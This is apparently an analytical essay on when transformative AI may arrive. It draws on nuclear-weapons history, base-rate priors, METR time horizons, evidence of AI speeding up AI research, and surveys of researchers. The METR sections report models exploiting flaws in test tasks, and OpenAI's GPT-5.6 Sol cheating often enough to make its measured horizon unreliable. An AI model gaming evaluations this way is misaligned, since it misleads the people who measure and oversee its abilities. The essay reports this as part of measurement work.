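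Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. He later said that he thought of the chain reaction as he crossed Southampton Row in London. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each split nucleus could split two more, and a large enough lump would sustain the reaction. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, places this on the morning after the speech. In another of Szilard's accounts, *England 1933* (1967), he is simply strolling through London that autumn. The street corner may be a later embellishment, but Szilard had the idea by March 1934, when he applied for his first patent on it.

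Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. In the last days of 1938, having given up on the idea, he asked the British Admiralty, which held the secret patent, to withdraw it. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element about half as heavy, which meant the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard cancelled his request a month later.

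Other physicists were divided. Lev Landau said in 1934 that atomic energy required only a neutron-induced reaction that released more neutrons. He was right, but he gave no date. Frédéric Joliot-Curie expected explosive chain reactions. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed. According to Badash and colleagues, even the optimists expected progress to come from better versions of known methods, and nobody expected a nucleus to break into large pieces. Rutherford's calculation was a good reason to doubt accelerators as a source of energy, but it was weak evidence about what physicists would discover in the next twelve years.

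### 1939: ten per cent

On 25 January 1939, weeks after the discovery of fission, John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his laboratory notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he noted that if splitting uranium also released neutrons, the reaction might keep itself going.

Szilard wanted physicists to keep such results from the Germans, and he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to suggest this to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons. Fermi answered "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that such a chance "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

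Badash and colleagues confirm that Fermi said "Nuts!", date the remark to around 1 February 1939, and agree that he thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify secrecy. The figure of ten per cent and Rabi's reply come from Szilard's recollections, recorded about twenty years later, so the gist of the exchange is probably more reliable than the number.

People who warn about AI still tell the story. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Fermi reconsiders after Rabi's reply. Szilard remembered it differently. He said both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi did agree in March to delay publication, but by then experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons.

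Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, since one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen. Rabi disputed what Fermi was prepared to do about it, not the number itself. Rabi was not naturally alarmist, and in 1933 he had publicly agreed with Rutherford.

By the end of April, physicists in Paris and New York had measured between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5), and newspapers were writing about bombs that could destroy cities. The remaining dispute was whether anyone could build one. Bohr argued that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form that slow neutrons can split, would take "the entire efforts of a country", by which he meant that nobody would do it. He was roughly right about the scale of the work, but the United States went on to do it during the war, at a cost of two billion dollars.

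In 1939, most physicists thought that if anyone built an atomic bomb, it would be the next generation. Even Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August, which Szilard drafted as a warning, said the bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, rather than the tons others had assumed. Six years before Hiroshima, experts knew such a bomb was conceivable, but most badly misjudged how soon it could be built.

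### 1944 and 1945: dates and sizes

By the summer of 1944, eighteen months after the first controlled chain reaction, a vast secret project was producing bomb material. Its physicists could calculate that either of their two bomb designs would be destructive enough to justify the effort. They still did not know how much material a bomb would need, so they could not be sure of having one before the war ended.

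In April 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported to the Secretary of War in *Atomic Fission Bombs* that scientific difficulties had ended hopes of having an implosion bomb, the more complicated design, by late spring. He expected a simpler bomb to be ready about 1 August. The United States dropped that bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

He was much less accurate about the size of the explosion. Three months before the July test, he expected an implosion bomb to explode with the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. After the test, his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* put the figure above 15,000 to 20,000 tons and called the result a success "beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone". His earlier estimate was wrong by a factor of about three, even though he had the best information in the world.

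The nuclear record can't establish which of these years 2026 resembles, because the answer depends on what one already believes about AI. Those who think AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet will compare 2026 to 1933, when the calculations against atomic power were sound and the decisive discovery was five years away. Others think companies mostly have to spend more money on methods they already have, and they will compare it to 1939 or later.

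### A case that people remember because it came true

*New report* (2015) introduces a 72-page study by Katja Grace on whether Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and reduced the danger from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the study because people cite Szilard as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead. They cite him because he was right. If the chain reaction he patented had never worked, he probably wouldn't have been the subject of such a long study.

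Badash and colleagues also found many predictions that failed. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. In 1922 Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. A Berlin physicist tried to split atoms with lightning on a Swiss mountain. In 1924 J. B. S. Haldane thought that people would travel to the moon before they could use atomic energy, but atomic energy came first.

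H. G. Wells did much better. His novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, depicts atomic bombs destroying the world's great cities in a war in 1956. But novelists have imagined many weapons, and readers have forgotten most of them. Judging how far to trust a confident prediction of a world-changing technology would require a list of all such predictions, including the failures that nobody wrote down.

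Ord (2022) studied the atomic bomb for lessons about AI, but warns that the process might not go the same way twice. He would treat the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. Read this way, the case gives good examples of how experts go wrong but does not give a probability.

### Counting technologies of the same size

One way to estimate a probability is to count how often technologies this important have appeared. Nate Silver puts five examples, including nuclear weapons, at level 9 of his scale and three at level 8. He offered them as illustrations, not a complete list, and the estimate changes enormously depending on which technologies are counted and the starting date.

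The table assumes that level 9 technologies arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the rate is r per year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − e^(−25r).

| What counts as a 9 | Period | Number | Chance of another within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, the wheel, the printing press, nuclear weapons | The last 10,000 years | 4 | 1% |
| "Technology of the millennium", taken literally | Any 1,000 years | 1 | 2.5% |
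| The printing press, nuclear weapons | Since 1450 | 2 | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons | Since 1900 | 1 | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, antibiotics, synthetic fertiliser, the computer | Since 1900 | 4 | 55% |

The last row adds three inventions that Silver does not list at level 9 but a reasonable person might. Synthetic fertiliser, for example, feeds a large share of humanity. The estimate for level 8 is just as uncertain. If "technology of the century" literally means one per century, the chance of another level 8 technology within 25 years is 22%. Counting Silver's three examples (electricity, cars and the internet) from about 1880 gives 40%.

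The recent periods are probably the better guide, because far more people do research now than in 1450, but those periods contain very few events. Starting a count shortly before a known event also makes the rate look higher than it is. These are the chances of any technology reaching level 9, so some of that probability belongs to biotechnology, or to something nobody is thinking about.

### A starting probability from seventy years of trying

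*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, takes a different approach that depends on how long people have been trying to build AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is the probability someone starts with before looking at the detailed evidence. To set one, Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not yet exist.

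The simplest version of the model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains with diagrams, treats each calendar year as one attempt. Every attempt has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each failure is a reason to think it is lower. The chance of success over the next n years then follows in five steps:

1. Suppose the chance of success in the very first year was 1/m. This is like starting with m imaginary years of experience, one of which was a success.
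2. After t real years of failure, there is still one success, now in m + t years. The chance of success next year is 1/(m + t).
3. The chance that next year fails is therefore (m + t − 1)/(m + t). If it does, the chance that the year after fails is (m + t)/(m + t + 1), and so on.
4. To get the chance of n more failures in a row, multiply n of these fractions. The top of each cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (m + t − 1)/(m + t − 1 + n).
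5. The chance of at least one success is 1 minus that, or **n/(m + t − 1 + n)**.

For AGI by 2051, t is 70 and n is 25. The table's last column gives the formula's result for several values of m. The column before it gives the chance that the same person would have assigned in 1956 to AGI within 25 years.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 25 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within 25 years, as seen in 2026 |
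|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 26% |
| 1 in 50 | 34% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 in 300 | 8% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event when nothing else is known about it. Davidson rejects it here because it implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year of research. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He chose that range by considering what would be sensible for broader classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.

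Seventy years without AGI should lower one's estimate only slightly, unless one was very optimistic in 1956. For someone who began with a 1 in 300 chance per year, they lower the chance of AGI in the next 25 years from 8% to 6%. The decades of failed attempts are therefore weak evidence against AGI by 2051. This model gives a very low probability only if one believed from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries.

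Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because people put far more effort into AI in 2026 than in 1976. Davidson tried counting each fixed percentage increase in total research work, or in computing power, as one attempt. Both have grown so fast that a few recent years contain a large share of all the attempts. Under his central assumptions, he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research work, and 15% when counting computing power.

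Davidson then combined the three and put an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. His report also gives about 13% for 2060, which suggests a little over 10% by 2051. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

Some readers reject the whole approach. In a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, one argues that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, and calls the method useless. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, but Davidson argues that the model does not require the trials to be real attempts. They are a way to assign probabilities to how much total effort AGI will take, and anyone who dislikes them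 can assign those probabilities directly. The stronger objection is that the result depends heavily on the chance assigned to the first year, which hardly any evidence constrains.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, points out that the same starting probability should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or a cure for ageing. That isn't absurd, since if ten such projects each had a 6% chance, we would expect fewer than one to succeed by 2051. But it shows that the calendar-year version uses little information specific to AI.

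### How strong the evidence has to be

In his essay on the burden of proof, Holden Karnofsky uses these starting probabilities to answer people who find forecasts of transformative AI too wild to take seriously. He thinks their reaction is reasonable, and that the way to examine it is to turn it into a number. He estimates that AI able to do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology has a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

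Matching nuclear weapons is a much easier test than making this the most important century in history, because a level 9 technology does not have to be the most important ever, and the last century already produced one. A sceptic may say that few centuries can be the most important. If humanity has existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, the chance for this century starts between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is not typical, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, but his starting probability is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

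Davidson's figures provide a more useful standard. To move from 13% by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50%, one needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2060 as if it is not. That is a substantial requirement, but ordinary evidence often meets it. For example, if a medical test detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, a positive result is seven times as likely for someone with the disease as for someone without it.

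Karnofsky also discusses the complaint that researchers have always said human-level AI was just around the corner. He cites a review of past forecasts that found that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. So the record contains only one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI. That is still a reason for caution, particularly because founders of the field were among those who were wrong. Karnofsky discloses in the essay that he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, which produced both that review and Davidson's report.

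### The long-run growth record

Sceptics can also point out that world output has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and that growth in the richest countries has, if anything, slowed. Karnofsky finds this a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI before 2036. For later dates, he answers that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, so the two steady centuries could be a pause in that acceleration.

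David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which Karnofsky summarises, fits a curve to that longer history and projects it forward. The curve reaches explosive growth, which Karnofsky defines as more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and goods, and these support more people. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, as in the model of AI research with r above 1. The loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children, but AI that could do research might restore it, because extra output could then fund extra researchers.

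In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson divided the same history into three periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), each roughly a hundred times faster than the last. He thought this pattern weakly suggested that another stage might begin within a century, with an economy that doubled in days. His prediction is based on only three earlier stages, which is a very small sample.

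Both projections suggest that growth may speed up again, but the data don't identify AI as the cause. That claim needs an argument about what AI can do, such as the chain in the previous section. The figures for ancient output are also largely educated guesses, and growth stayed roughly steady in the two centuries with the best data. In a separate report on growth, Davidson concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

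The growth record has a further weakness for the comparison with nuclear weapons, because growth figures alone don't show that they were invented. World output grew by a few per cent a year both before and after 1945.

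## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

Test results contain much more information about AI itself than growth figures or lists of inventions do. But Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) often saturate within two years of release. The best models then get nearly everything right, so the test can no longer rank them. Projecting a trend to 2051 therefore requires a unit with no upper limit.

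METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and most discussions of how fast AI is improving now refer to it.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

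1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it estimates how long a person would need.
3. It gives the AI model six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the test, and normally count these as failures.
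4. It fits a curve to the results, which shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve is logistic and has the form **p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)**, where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

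A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon, on METR's older set of tasks, as 4 hours 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two points gives b of about 0.58 and implies 95% success on tasks of about two minutes. METR does not publish horizons for very high success rates, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

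### From four minutes to more than sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
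| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, so its current values for the older models differ somewhat from these. The horizon still grew about 200-fold in three years.

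The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The chart is therefore good evidence of fast progress up to early 2026, but it can hardly show whether progress has sped up or slowed since.

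### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time depends on the starting year. It is 196 days for models since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for those since 2023 (about 7-fold), and 89 days for those since 2024 (about 17-fold).

The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks used. It was 165 days since 2023 with METR's older set and 131 with the newer one. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of the first GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured trend steeper. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

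The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests, offers a partial check. Cunningham and colleagues used it to study the feedback loop. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.7 months.

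So about four months is a reasonable central figure for recent years. But the check isn't independent, since the rule of thumb comes from models that appear on both charts. The index also consists of benchmark scores, so it has the same bias towards problems with clear answers.

METR compared its original data with several types of curve and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. METR cannot rule out an S-shaped curve that later levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Estimating where it would level off would require data that do not exist yet.

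### Clean tasks and messy work

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance, and that METR's chart covers only software. He adds that a software engineer's real job may be to oversee a project for months. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He criticises METR for using completion times from a small, unrepresentative group of people. He also argues that its tasks differ from real work in that the model has nobody to coordinate with, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

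METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks suit someone new to a project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. A person who knows the code well may finish the same work far sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR also found that AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. In nine benchmarks from other areas, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, horizons grew at broadly similar rates but from very different levels.

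Marcus's objection to the 50% success rate is weaker as an argument about the speed of progress, because the 50% and 80% time horizons on METR's tasks have grown at similar rates. A stricter standard would delay every projected date by a fixed number of doublings, but only if the two horizons also grow at similar rates on real work, and data from AI companies suggest that they may not.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks that its staff gave them. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but in only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

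Naam calculates from such data that AI's success rate on real tasks at OpenAI falls to 80% when the tasks take a person about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. At Google, it falls to 80% at about nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's chart would give a task length 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam thinks the gap between his figures and the extrapolation is widening.

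OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough test of this, assuming that tasks in the two groups take three and six hours respectively. On METR's type of curve, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work rose from just under an hour in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17. By this calculation, both sides are partly right, because OpenAI's agents rapidly got better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly improved at finishing short ones reliably.

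This is only an illustration, because each curve is drawn through just two points, so an error in either would shift it, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate understates the improvement if they give better models harder work, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

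### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback loop depends more on how much AI speeds up research than on how long a task it can do. People's own estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median answers were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. When METR measured speed in a study, it found that people worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though it thought this too low because those who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

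METR treats that last figure as very weak evidence, because the employees put little effort into answering informal polls and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes them at length ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they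 had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), but considers that share very uncertain. People still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident in this conclusion.

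This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research, because outsiders with access to internal data produced it and some of them had not expected it. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who makes his own estimates of such speed-ups, had expected a gain of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR takes no payment for its work, but readers still have to trust it more than they should need to, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

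METR also notes that the doubling could be misleading because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but don't settle how much AI contributed. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's estimate of 14. That comparison uses a different baseline, but it doesn't suggest that progress has doubled across the industry.

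A METR experiment on a single research problem also gave modest results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the project's 78th record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. AI was cheaper than human work only for budgets up to $3,300 at best. The test was hard because people had already made the starting version very fast, and the newest models may do better.

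Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, but this share does not show how much faster the work went. If that 26% took no time at all and the rest went on as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check the results. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the company's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

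Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said people came up with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

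### From a trend to a date

Turning any of these trends into a forecast requires deciding what level would count as a milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "automated coder", an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. It originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that this method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

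Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If an automated coder needs a 50% horizon of one working month (160 hours), that is 3.7 doublings away, but if it needs ten working years (20,000 hours), that is 10.7 doublings away.

| Horizon needed | If it doubles every 89 days | If it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| Ten working years | September 2028 | November 2031 |

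The dates in the table span almost five years, even though each uses the same starting point and one of METR's doubling times. The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, which would take two years at the slower rate. Naam's 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's real work would add another five doublings, which would take 15 months to nearly three years.

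Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to set the required amount of compute. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates for a simple version are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

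This method depends less on a guess about how much uplift an automated coder would need. If the requirement were 32, as in the full model, the automated coder would arrive only about four months later. If today's uplift were 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study, the date would move to May 2029. The weak point is the doubling time, which comes partly from the Anthropic staff surveys whose reliability METR doubts. Lifland and colleagues answer that people who always exaggerate by the same amount would still report the growth rate correctly. That is true, but people may exaggerate more now if their excitement about AI has grown along with its abilities.

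All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. I would give this agreement less weight than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the inputs and the methods share the rest of the model. In their final forecasts, the forecasters also consider factors outside the model and assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

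| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median is about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but his 90% date is 40 years later. He therefore gives more than a 10% chance that no automated coder will exist by 2051, even if nobody slows down on purpose.

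The exact doubling time matters little for a deadline as distant as 2051. Even if the horizon doubled every 196 days until 2030 and only every two years after that, perhaps because companies could no longer keep increasing their spending on chips, it would reach ten working years around the end of 2036. The trend would miss the 2051 deadline only if it nearly stopped, or if a long horizon on clean tasks were the wrong test of whether AI can replace programmers.

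### Why better scores do not measure impact

No point on these curves corresponds to level 9 on Silver's scale. An automated coder would transform the software industry, but whether its wider effects matched those of nuclear weapons would depend on what else it could do and how people used it. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model that can do a month of programming might still be unable to do an afternoon's work in some other jobs.

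Impact also need not grow in proportion to the score. Going from four minutes to eight and going from 8 hours to 16 are each one doubling of the time horizon, but either could matter more to a business, depending on its tasks. For some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, a single ability outside software may be enough, and METR's tasks don't test for such abilities.

Asking people what they would give up to keep a tool comes closer to measuring its impact. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Those are large sacrifices, but the respondents build AI and work mainly with code, so people in a hospital or a navy might answer very differently.

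## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asks researchers to estimate the date directly instead of extrapolating a trend. It has done this four times since 2016, with almost the same questions each time. The respondents know the technology well, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress.

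### Who answers

AI Impacts sends its survey individually to everyone it can reach who recently published at leading AI research venues. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Since 2023 it has used six venues. The response rate fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in the newest survey. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies for the newest survey, of which AI Impacts analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

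Nine in ten people invited don't respond, so those who do may be unrepresentative. AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". That year, AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. If they too expect faster progress than academics do, the underrepresentation of both groups makes the published dates somewhat too late.

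### From three answers to one curve

The published date comes from a calculation in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the three pairs. The chance of arrival around t years from now is proportional to **t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)**, where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over time. AI Impacts chooses the k and θ that bring the curve's probabilities closest to the respondent's.
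3. For every future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all the respondents' cumulative probabilities. The year in which this mean reaches 50% is the headline date.

In 2023, the median answers to the question in step 1 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 nearly matches them, reaching those probabilities after 5, 20 and 53 years. It gives a 60% chance of HLMI within 25 years. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a belief that HLMI may never come.

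| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.

Most of the change in HLMI forecasts came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched. Over the same period, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their view of particular abilities, although they already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those forecasts had less room to move.

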